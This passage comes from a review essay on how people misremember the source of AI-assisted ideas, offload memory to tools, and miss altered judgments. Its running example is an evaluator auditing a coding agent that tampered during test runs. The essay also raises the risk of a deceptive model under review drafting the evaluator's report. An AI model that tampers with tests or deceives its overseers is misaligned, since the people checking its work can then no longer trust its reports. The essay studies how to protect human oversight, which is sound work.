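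Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better when they use AI consistently, either throughout or not at all. But the same results could arise without better memory. Participants could see only the sentence from their work, and if they guessed the idea's source largely from that sentence, they would be right whenever both had the same source. In that case, an evaluator who hands the whole report to an assistant may remember no more about each finding and only have a simpler rule for guessing its source.

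Zindulka and colleagues also separated memory from guessing with a multinomial processing tree, which models each answer as the result of a series of steps. A person first recognises the sentence or doesn't, then remembers its source or doesn't, and guesses if they don't. In the model's estimates, participants recognised 86% of their sentences. Among those, they remembered the idea's source 39% of the time and the wording's source 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the wording, choosing AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for wording.

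People with no source memory who guessed at those rates would still have identified 43% of the AI's ideas. Participants who had written up those ideas themselves identified a smaller share. The model cannot account for this, because it uses the same memory and guessing rates for all four kinds of sentence and does not allow for remembering the wrong source. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that the model misses some of the pattern in individual answers, and they treat its estimates as averages.

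Participants identified the source of wording better than the source of ideas, partly because they could see the wording during the test. Of those who completed the test, 58% said that style, such as tone, length or British or American English, could help them decide. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains most of the result, since people in other studies identify AI text only 50% to 55% of the time. But those people were usually judging strangers' writing, and recognising one's own is probably easier.

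### Confident either way

Participants' confidence hardly reflected how much they had forgotten. Their confidence averaged 85.2 out of 100 when they judged the source of ideas they had produced and worded alone, and 80.0 for AI ideas they had put in their own words. Accuracy was about 55 percentage points lower in the second case, while confidence was about five points lower.

People could still use low confidence as a warning if they felt less sure when they were wrong. When asked about ideas in sentences made without AI, participants were about 11 points more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. The gap was five points for sentences made entirely with AI, and less than two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the mixed cases. For AI ideas in participants' own words, greater confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. Confidence was more useful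 for wording, where participants were surer of correct answers in all four cases.

At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. They overestimated their score by 12% for ideas and 6% for wording in relative terms, so someone who scored 60% on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. The overestimates were fairly mild, but participants who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the others.

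If an evaluator and an AI assistant both worked on a finding, the evaluator gives a colleague little useful information by saying "I'm sure that was my own finding."

### How far the result reaches

Participants spent about 75 minutes on 40 ideas and 40 sentences, or less than two minutes on each pair. The sentences were short and similar, and no one had a reason to remember them. An evaluator who has spent a week on the logs and expects questions about them has many more details to remember, such as an odd file name or an argument with a colleague. Those details should improve source memory. But when the assistant supplied an idea or wording in a few seconds, the evaluator may have as few details to remember as these participants did.

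The experiment also prevented people in the AI condition from typing their own text. They could only paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it. At work, people usually rewrite AI text and combine it with their own, which could make the sources even harder to tell apart or make their own contribution easier to remember.

The copying rule makes some of the mistakes debatable. A participant who already had an idea could enter it in the AI condition only by getting the chatbot to write it first. The researchers would count the idea as made with AI, while the participant might reasonably remember it as their own. The phrase "with AI support" is also ambiguous, since someone who chose one of ten suggestions and then developed it may feel they came up with the result. Such cases could explain part of the 62%, though it's hard to know how much.

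No participants worked with a human partner, so the experiment cannot show that people confuse their own work with an AI's more than with a colleague's. The older experiments suggest that people would have similar trouble telling a junior colleague's ideas from their own. Participants also did not look for errors, so the results do not show that people who forget an idea's source are worse at noticing when the idea is wrong.

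### Related work in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication yet. In the nearest follow-up, people read statements rather than writing with AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three sites had content written by AI, such as ChatGPT's, and three had content written by people. Participants then took an unannounced test in which they had to identify the site each statement had come from.

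People who forget which site a statement came from may still remember that it was an AI site. If so, they would tend to name another AI site by mistake rather than a human-written one. Metzger and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how often people remembered only the type of source. The estimate was zero for AI sites and 12% for human-written sites. Participants recognised the statements well but hardly ever remembered the individual sites either, so they may never have paid attention to the sources. An overseer who reads an AI-written summary next to the original logs could be equally inattentive to the source of each statement, which matters more in oversight than in a quiz.

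The way chatbots talk to people might also make the confusion worse. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) describes "attribution laundering", in which a chatbot does the substantive thinking and then credits the user with the insight. If the evaluator's assistant proposed the pattern in the six runs and later referred to "your point about ambiguous instructions", the evaluator would have a false clue about where the point came from. Tuor offers an argument and no experiment, but the argument is worth taking seriously because, under the source monitoring framework, people use whatever clues they have to judge where an idea came from.

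### What the confusion costs an overseer

Suppose an evaluator writes a report of 20 findings in their own words, ten that they discovered and ten that an AI assistant proposed. If the rates from Zindulka and colleagues applied, and ignoring any findings the evaluator had forgotten, the evaluator would later remember about nine of their own findings and six of the assistant's as theirs. About 40% of the findings they thought of as their own would have come from the assistant.

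If the assistant had written everything instead, the evaluator would remember about six of their own findings and two of the assistant's as theirs. Only about a quarter of the findings they claimed would be the AI's, but they would also credit the AI with nearly four of their own. Putting an AI's claim into one's own words may help one understand it, but it also hides where the claim came from.

Misremembering where a claim came from does harm when it changes how the evaluator treats the claim. The evaluator's own findings normally come from reading the logs, so a finding that feels like their own will also feel checked. When the colleague asks whether the agent really tampered only where its instructions were ambiguous, the evaluator may answer that they saw it in the logs, when in fact the assistant suggested it and nobody checked. Zindulka and colleagues also warn that people may trust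 a document too much if they misremember AI content as their own. Their experiment supports the idea that people misremember in this way. It is plausible, but untested, that people then skip checks they would otherwise have made.

The opposite mistake, crediting the assistant with one's own finding, usually does less harm. The evaluator may spend an hour or so rechecking something they had already established, and over time they could also come to underrate their own judgment. In the University of Bayreuth's press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka warns of this too, and argues that asking people afterwards how they made something does not produce realistic answers. A laboratory that asked its evaluators at the end of a quarter which findings an AI had proposed would therefore need records made during the work to trust their answers.

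For the colleague's decision, who proposed a claim matters less than whether anyone checked it, but people can also misremember whether they checked, through the same kind of confusion. Johnson and Mitchell's examples of everyday source monitoring include deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. An evaluator who meant to search the 194 clean runs for ambiguous instructions, but was called into a meeting first, could later remember having searched them.

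## Letting a partner or a machine do the remembering

An evaluator who has forgotten a finding, or where it came from, can usually look it up. The logs, the draft and the conversation with the assistant may all still exist, and they don't fade as memories do. If a colleague asks about the finding and gets a correct answer within the hour, it hardly matters whether the evaluator remembered it or looked it up.

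People have always relied on notes, files and each other for some of what they need to know at work, which leaves them free to think about other things. AI might improve on these habits. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) argues that AI systems could act as an institution's memory, retrieving past decisions and lessons so that people repeat fewer mistakes. For example, an evaluator's assistant might find a similar case of tampering from two years ago that nobody on the team remembers. On this view, forgetting is harmless as long as another person or a system can reliably supply what was forgotten.

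### How people divide the work of remembering

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory in 1985, at first to describe couples and families. In a transactive memory system, each partner remembers some things and knows what the other remembers. One might remember friends' birthdays, and the other when the car needs a service. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) explains that people carry a mental directory of who knows what, much as they remember which book contains a fact without remembering the fact.

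Such a system works only if the partners have an accurate enough idea of who knows what and can get the information when they want it, according to *Collaborative Wayfinding* (2026), a review of how groups find their way. In research on teams, another condition is that members trust each other's expertise. An overseer also needs good grounds for that trust, because a partner who is confidently wrong is worse than having no partner.

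Suppose one of the evaluator's colleagues built the test environment and remembers all its faults. The evaluator can safely forget those faults if they know whom to ask, and if the colleague is right about them and still works there.

### When people expect a computer to remember

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) asked whether people treat computers as memory partners. In one experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search Tools* (2025) reports that those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more of them. Participants also often remembered the folder where they had saved a fact better than the fact itself, according to an article in Nature.

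This became known as the "Google effect", although the British Psychological Society pointed out that the study did not involve the internet. Writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result. The finding fits the view that forgetting is harmless, since people seem to forget what they can look up but remember where to find it.

The effect has a mixed replication record. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* describes the first of the 2011 experiments, in which participants answered trivia questions and then pressed keys to show the colours of printed words. They were slightly slower when the words related to computers, which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made them think of looking up the answers. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Evaluating the replicability of social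 science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) and did not find the effect. Another replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020), did not confirm it either.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) therefore cites the 2011 paper "as lineage rather than evidence". That may be too cautious about the paper's experiment on saving, because whether hard questions make people think of computers has little to do with whether they remember what they saved. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, as long as the saving seems reliable.

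*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons from 22 articles, found a moderate average effect, but that average is a poor guide to how much people forget of what they save. The individual effects ranged from d = −0.85 to d = 4.38, and the studies measured very different outcomes. One group of studies, with an average effect of 0.91, measured how highly people rated their own memory and intelligence. Another, with an average of 0.73, included a study of smartphone-based memory training for older adults.

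### What people gain by saving

Saving something can also make it easier to learn the next thing. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, had 20 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz study pairs of word lists, each list in its own file. After the first list, the students either saved the file, knowing they could study it again before being tested on it, or closed it without saving. They then studied the second list, and recalled 43% of it if they had saved the first and 33% if they had not.

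In a second experiment, 48 students heard that saving did not always work. Again, those whose saved files opened normally recalled more of the second list after saving the first (39% compared with 30%). Those whose saved files never opened recalled 35% whether or not they had saved the first list. In a third experiment, saving had no benefit when the first list had only two words, presumably because the students could easily keep them in mind.

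In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm attributes the boost to people no longer working to remember what they have saved and putting that effort into the new material. If so, an evaluator who trusts the archive might take in the next set of logs better. But Stone and Storm did not analyse memory for the first list, so their results cannot show that forgetting it caused the improvement. The students had also studied the first list before saving it, whereas an evaluator can file an AI draft after a single quick reading.

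### Offloading and the intention to learn

Cognitive offloading means using a tool or an outside record to reduce the mental work of a task. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments on how it affects memory, with 172 participants in each. In the first, students copied 20 patterns of 12 pictures by dragging the pictures across a tablet screen. They could never see the original and their copy at the same time, so they could either look back often and keep little in mind or memorise more at each look. Half had to wait two seconds each time before seeing the original, which made looking back less attractive.

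Students without the delay looked at each original 3.6 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. This offloading helped them finish each pattern faster, in 49 seconds rather than 55, even excluding the time the others spent waiting, and they made about as few errors. But it also made their memory worse. In a surprise test afterwards, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for students who had faced the delay.

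In the second experiment the patterns had eight pictures, and half of the students knew that a memory test would follow. On average, they put this many of the eight pictures in the right place:

| | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the test | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Knew about the test | 5.2 | 6.3 |

Knowing about the test helped about as much as the delay did, partly because students who knew about it looked back less often. But even among students who expected the test, those who could look back freely remembered about one picture fewer.

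The third experiment forced some students to offload as much as possible. Those who knew about the test almost completely made up for the loss, so offloading need not damage memory if people try to remember the material anyway. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) also found that when looking back was easy, people offloaded more and did better on a simultaneous second task, so offloading seems to free some mental capacity.

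This is encouraging for overseers who must use an assistant, because they could still study the findings as if for an exam. However, every student in the 2021 experiments had to handle every picture, even when offloading. An evaluator who works from an AI summary may never open some of the logs, and intending to remember can't help with logs they never saw.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

Looking things up works only if people realise they need to. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet can make people overestimate what they know themselves. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes this as mistaking access to information for knowledge "in the head". According to *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem*, the psychologist Adrian Ward also found that people who used Google to answer a ten-question quiz rated their own memory and thinking more highly than those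 who did not.

*Doom Researching* suggests that generative AI may strengthen this illusion because it turns information into fluent text that resembles the user's own reasoning. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. If it is true, the evaluator might feel that they know why the agent tampered and answer the colleague without opening the archive that would have corrected them.

### Language models as memory partners

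Few studies have tested language models in this role directly. *Chat GPT as cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who studied with ChatGPT did worse on a later test than people who studied in traditional ways. The margin was 11%, according to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*. But people with ChatGPT studied for only 3.2 hours on average, while the others put in 5.8 hours, so some of the difference may come from studying less.

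In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye about working with AI as a memory partner. Students who divided the work with the tool and actively reworked its output were more likely to report thinking critically about it. Confidence in the partnership had no direct link to critical thinking. The survey measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question about the students' own behaviour, and it cannot show causation.

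Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used AI for tasks such as writing and programming. They generally trusted it to polish text whose content they already knew, but felt they had to check facts that it supplied. They were less inclined to check what experienced human colleagues told them. One participant complained that an assistant's knowledge of the user did not carry over to a new conversation: "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again."

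Some assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. In *AI Never Forgets*, a study of ChatGPT's memory feature, most participants were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them. Such notes are also not a neutral record. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what five AI models wrote down after a user made a passing remark in a chat about something else, such as organising a garage. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when the user had not made the remark.

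With these notes, DeepSeek's model was about eight percentage points more likely to leave out information that the user needed for a decision than it was after the same chat without the remark. The effect was smaller and less certain for the other models. An evaluator who once mentioned being tired of long tables might therefore get shorter summaries for months without knowing why, although nobody has tested this in oversight.

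### An overseer and a drafting assistant

Wegner's first condition is knowing who holds which information. The evaluator has to realise that the reasoning behind a finding is in the transcript and not in their own memory. But Zindulka and colleagues found that people often remember an AI's idea as their own, and an evaluator who makes that mistake has no reason to search the transcript.

The evaluator must also be able to retrieve the information, and a saved transcript is safer to rely on than an assistant's later explanation. The transcript doesn't change, but an assistant that answers a question three weeks later composes a new reply. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* contrasts human memory, which reconstructs the past and can distort it, with technological records, which reproduce it faithfully. An assistant explaining an old finding resembles human memory in this respect, because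 it may produce a convincing reason that played no part in the original analysis.

Even a perfect transcript helps only if someone opens it, and an evaluator who has forgotten a figure may see no reason to check. A human partner might speak up without being asked. People interviewed by Meske and colleagues said their coworkers approached them unprompted, while the AI mostly waited for instructions and rarely offered a different opinion.

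What the evaluator hands over matters too. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) points out that search engines take over memory, while generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation. An evaluator who works out a conclusion and files the notes has a record of their own reasons. But if the assistant proposes the conclusion and the evaluator replies "fine, but shorter", the transcript contains only the assistant's argument and the approval. It does not show why the evaluator found the argument convincing or whether they opened any logs. The evaluator may have approved it only because it sounded right, in which case there is no further reason to recover.

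The condition of well-founded trust is hardest to meet when the assistant runs on the model under review, or on a close relative. The evaluator needs to keep track of the evidence against that model, such as a run that looked suspicious or an objection they considered and dropped. If the assistant left these out of the draft, asking it again may not recover them, because even an honest model that misread a log once may well misread it again. Relying on the assistant's account is worse still if the model is deceptive, and the evaluator is running the test partly because nobody yet knows how far to trust it.

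Raw logs are a much better substitute for memory, provided the agent could not edit them. An evaluator who forgets what happened in run 143 can reread the log, but it doesn't record the doubts they had while reading it, which are harder to recover unless they wrote them down.

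## Essay experiments: recall and the feeling of ownership

Evaluators need to know roughly what a report says before they can recover the reasons behind it. In the best-known experiment on writing with AI, most students who had just finished an essay with ChatGPT could not quote from it correctly. Students who used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their essays than students who wrote alone. The evidence on quoting is strong for such a small experiment, but quoting is a poor measure of understanding. The evidence for the experiment's more famous claims, about brain activity and lasting effects, is much weaker.

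### Three groups of students

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 participants into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with Google search, excluding its AI answers, and the third with no tools. The participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* They had 20 minutes to answer a question from the SAT, a US college admission test, such as whether we should always think before we speak.

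Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions, always under the same condition, while wearing a cap that recorded brain activity. The researchers interviewed them after every session, and human teachers and an AI system scored the essays. In a fourth session, 18 of the students switched from using ChatGPT to writing unaided, or the reverse. The experiment took four months.

After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly from the essay they had written minutes earlier, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap is 72 percentage points, though with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 41 to 86 points. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

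The ChatGPT group also reported the least ownership in the interviews, while the unaided group reported the most and the search group fell in between. According to the summary of results by Kosmyna and colleagues, ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting its answers with little editing by the third session.

That summary mentions poor quoting only for the first session. By the second, every student knew that the interviewer might ask for a quotation, so only the first session was a surprise test. An evaluator who expects questions about a report is like the students in the later sessions.

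In the fourth session, students wrote about a topic they had already covered. Those who used ChatGPT for the first time wrote essays that mostly scored above average. Teachers also gave good scores to those who stopped using it, but these students reused phrases from their ChatGPT sessions. Both groups had mixed feelings of ownership over their essays.

### Problems with the results

In a commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) welcomed the research but asked for more conservative conclusions. They calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same formula, the more usual 80% chance would take about 100 participants, still nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies miss real effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are. Some comparisons between essay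 topics used only two to four essays per group.

The gap in quoting was so wide that sample size is a smaller worry than how to interpret the result. Kosmyna and colleagues did not explain in detail how they matched the students' quotations to the essays. ChatGPT's sentences may also have been more complex, and so harder to repeat. And someone can understand an argument well without being able to recite a line of it. The interviewers asked students about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but the paper does not report the answers.

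A colleague who has the report open needs the evaluator to explain the conclusion, not to recite it.

The paper's account of the fourth session is contradictory. Stanković and colleagues point out that, in the results section, students who had stopped using ChatGPT quoted more accurately than those who had just started, but the discussion reports the opposite. The summary table lists "high memory recall" for both groups. Until the researchers resolve this, the fourth session cannot show whether earlier use of ChatGPT harms later recall.

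Even with consistent reporting, the session would be hard to interpret. Students who switched to ChatGPT had already written about the topic unaided and may have remembered their first essay. No group returned to a topic with the same tool, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic.

The search group could quote their essays as well as the students who had no tools, which counts against the claim that relying on tools weakens memory. One explanation is that searching leaves people with most of the work. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* points out that they have to choose keywords, open pages and compare sources, whereas an AI system gives them a finished answer. Another explanation is that the search group still had to write their own sentences. If the writing is what matters, an evaluator could use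 an assistant to find relevant logs and still remember the report well, provided they wrote it themselves.

Stanković and colleagues argue that the interview questions measured perceived authorship, so students who reported little ownership may have been accurately describing how much of the essay they had created. A student who pasted most of an essay from ChatGPT was right to say it was only partly theirs. An evaluator who says the same of a report gives their colleague useful information.

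Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the commentary. China's National Preprint Platform dates the paper 31 December 2025, which suggests a revised version, but the abstract there still says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed". The version of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* on the project's website is more cautious, calling for research into "any potential changes in learning skills" where the original paper refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills".

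### What the brain recordings can show

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Kosmyna and colleagues used it to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked. They report that connectivity was strongest and most widespread in students who wrote unaided, lower in the search group and lowest in the ChatGPT group.

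Stanković and colleagues object that the pattern was less consistent than this. In the paper, a "significant connection" is one that was stronger in one group than in another. The number of these connections does not show how strong a group's connections were in absolute terms, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity. In the beta frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group. The ChatGPT group also had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

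The number of comparisons matters too. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes and followed them with comparisons between particular groups or sessions. With the usual threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if the groups did not differ at all:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

A standard remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false alarms. Kosmyna and colleagues say they did this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they don't say what rate they allowed or exactly which tests they corrected. Some of the differences are probably real, but readers cannot tell how many.

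Even a real difference in connectivity could mean several things. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, working inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could come from a change of strategy or lower motivation. EEG also cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain, including the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories.

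The recordings are consistent with the unsurprising idea that pasting an essay takes less mental work than composing one. They cannot show whether the students understood less, and nobody recorded their brain activity after months of ordinary ChatGPT use. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann asked journalists not to write about "brain rot" or "damage", words the paper does not use.

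### Where the term "cognitive debt" comes from

The paper also popularised the term "cognitive debt", which adapts a metaphor from software. Oertel and colleagues recount that the programmer Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 to describe how releasing immature code saves time at first but can later bring development almost to a standstill. Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea to people who write with AI. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, takes their term to mean reduced neural engagement.

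Other researchers have since used the term differently. Storey applies it to teams whose members gradually lose their shared understanding of a software system. Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students, propose a cycle in which delegating work weakens people's ability to do it alone, which leads them to delegate more.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) gives the term a mathematical definition. In its model, person *i* has two quantities at time *t*:

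- *k*, cognitive capital, is the person's ability to reason and check work without AI.
- *b*, cognitive debt, is the gap between what current tasks demand and that unaided ability. The model treats it as a stock of AI-assisted outputs that the person could not independently reproduce, verify or correct.

Each person also chooses *a*, the share of demanding steps they hand to AI, and *x*, the amount of practice and checking they do, which reduces the debt. Suppose an assistant drafts 20 findings and the evaluator could independently verify and correct only 14 of them. The debt is then six findings, and working through two of those by hand would reduce it to four. A laboratory could measure this debt by asking evaluators to defend a sample of their findings.

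Kosmyna and colleagues did not measure debt in this way. Their title refers to its "accumulation", but ChatGPT users had to work without the tool only in the fourth session, which had few participants and contradictory reporting. The experiment gives good evidence that students could not quote what they had just produced with ChatGPT, but hardly any that a deficit built up over time.

### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

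People put their names to texts even when they feel little ownership of them. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people recruited online each produce four postcards from New York and upload them to a blog-style website. Each person wrote one postcard alone and made the other three with GPT-3, an early language model. They could change up to 30 words of an AI draft for one, picked from three drafts for another, and took a single draft as it was for the third.

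Participants then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. All three kinds of AI postcard felt clearly less like their own than the one they had written. Changing up to 30 words made no reliable difference to ownership, although the postcards were only about 100 to 200 words long. Making these changes gave people a greater feeling of control, and those who felt more in control tended to report somewhat more ownership.

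When participants uploaded the AI postcards, however, only six or seven of the 30 in each condition named the AI as an author. Most just signed their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, because people treated the system much as a politician treats a speechwriter. Seventeen participants thought nobody should have to label AI-assisted text. One of them thought leaving it unlabelled was fine as long as the user had reviewed it before sending.

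In a second experiment, 96 people received two ready-made postcards. The researchers said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter the other, but GPT-3 had written both. Participants were more likely to say that a text belonged to its ghostwriter when they believed the ghostwriter was human. If the same holds at work, a report drafted by a junior colleague might feel even less like the evaluator's own than one drafted by an AI.

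Evaluators are accountable for the reports they sign, unlike participants who wrote postcards about an imaginary holiday, so they may be more careful about disclosing AI help, especially where a laboratory requires it. But the experiments show that a person's name on a text is weak evidence that they feel it is theirs. A colleague who sees an evaluator's name on a report cannot infer that the evaluator regards the conclusions as their own.

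The feeling of ownership can also change with time. The students who used ChatGPT disowned their essays within minutes, whereas participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study later claimed many of the AI's ideas as their own, mostly ones they had put into their own words. These results are compatible because much of the students' essays was in ChatGPT's wording. An evaluator who rewrites an assistant's findings might accurately describe them as joint work when signing them, but remember them as their own a month later.

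### What people retain after studying with AI

Most of the larger studies measure how well students learned a subject, not how well they remember a text they produced. This matters because an evaluator can know a lot about coding agents and still forget the conclusions of a particular report.

Barcaui's trial had the longest delay before testing of any controlled comparison. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or with traditional sources such as textbooks and web searches. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5% (d = 0.68).

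Adjusting for the ChatGPT group's shorter study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5, with a margin of error from 1.9 to 11.1. Less study therefore accounted for roughly 40% of the gap, and Barcaui attributes the rest to shallower thinking. But the students reported their own study hours, which makes the adjustment imprecise, and nobody checked whether the traditional group avoided AI.

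The paper is also unclear about how much of the test covered what each student had studied. It describes every student as receiving one topic at random, but also describes all of them as studying the same set of topics. The test sampled the whole set. If each student prepared only one topic, most of the questions covered material they had at best heard in other people's presentations, and the result is weak evidence of how well they remembered their own work.

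The trial had no test straight after the presentations, so it cannot confirm Barcaui's claim that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The forgetting curves in the paper assume that everyone started with perfect knowledge. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate. The difference matters for an overseer because good notes or a review before the colleague's meeting would help with faster forgetting, but not much with an argument the overseer never understood.

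Records of everyday studying show a similar pattern. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring programs over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of retention. The dataset is far larger than those in the experiments, but other things also changed in those years, and the study measured learning rather than memory for writing.

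In an experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but the search users appeared to engage with the material in more depth, which suggests that ready-made answers have a drawback. In another study it describes, students who used ChatGPT reported becoming more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. An evaluator's absorption in drafting with an assistant is therefore not good evidence that they have understood the logs.

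However, most of the wider research on learning reports benefits from AI. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found that using language models was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials of language models as personalised study aids, with 955 students in total, and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations.

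Effects vary widely around that average. The review estimates that the effect in a new setting could fall anywhere between a loss of 0.81 and a gain of 1.88 standard deviations, and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The effect probably depends largely on what the AI does. A study aid that explains a topic or sets questions gives students more to think about, whereas an assistant that drafts the report takes over some of the thinking. The positive results therefore suggest that evaluators could learn from AI, but they are weak evidence that drafting with it is harmless.

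### From ownership to checking

Neither Kosmyna and colleagues nor Draxler and colleagues measured how carefully people checked their texts. Weaker ownership could change that in either direction.

Evaluators might check a report less if it does not feel like theirs, because they care less about it or regard its mistakes as the assistant's. They might instead check more, because someone who thinks of a draft as another author's work has a reason to ask where each claim came from and may be less embarrassed to find one wrong. Ownership might also make no difference if evaluators check because they will have to answer to the colleague. An evaluator who feels no attachment to a report can still go through every log because their name is on it.

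Comparing people who write alone with people who use AI cannot show whether the feeling of ownership itself matters, because the two groups also differ in how much they wrote and thought. A better test would keep the text and the work the same and change only the feeling of ownership. The second experiment by Draxler and colleagues came close, since an AI had written both postcards and only the supposed author differed. Researchers could give evaluators the same draft report under different labels, with some false claims in it and the logs to check them against, and see whether those who felt less ownership found fewer of the errors.

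## Whether people notice that their judgment has been changed

Since 2005, psychologists have run experiments in which they secretly alter people's choices and ask them to explain the result. In most of these experiments, people missed more than half of the changes. An evaluator might likewise not object if an assistant's edit changed "the agent tampered only where its instructions were ambiguous" to "the agent tampered whatever its instructions were", even though evaluators can remember a verdict after forgetting the report's wording. However, the participants were mainly volunteers and paid online workers, who judged faces, political statements and short texts and did not have to answer for their choices later.

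### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

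Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of their reasons could only apply to the photograph in their hand, such as liking the woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Other reasons fitted only the face they had originally chosen. Johansson and colleagues coined the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice.

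*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, because people may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive. In the study, 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page of the survey. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

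Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversals when the statements were general principles, and nearly half when they concerned current issues. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

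If evaluators behave like this, a fluent defence of a conclusion is weak evidence that they reached it themselves. This is a problem for the audits Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which staff explain their work aloud. An evaluator could give good reasons for a conclusion that an edit had added to the report, and believe they had held those reasons all along.

### How much people miss

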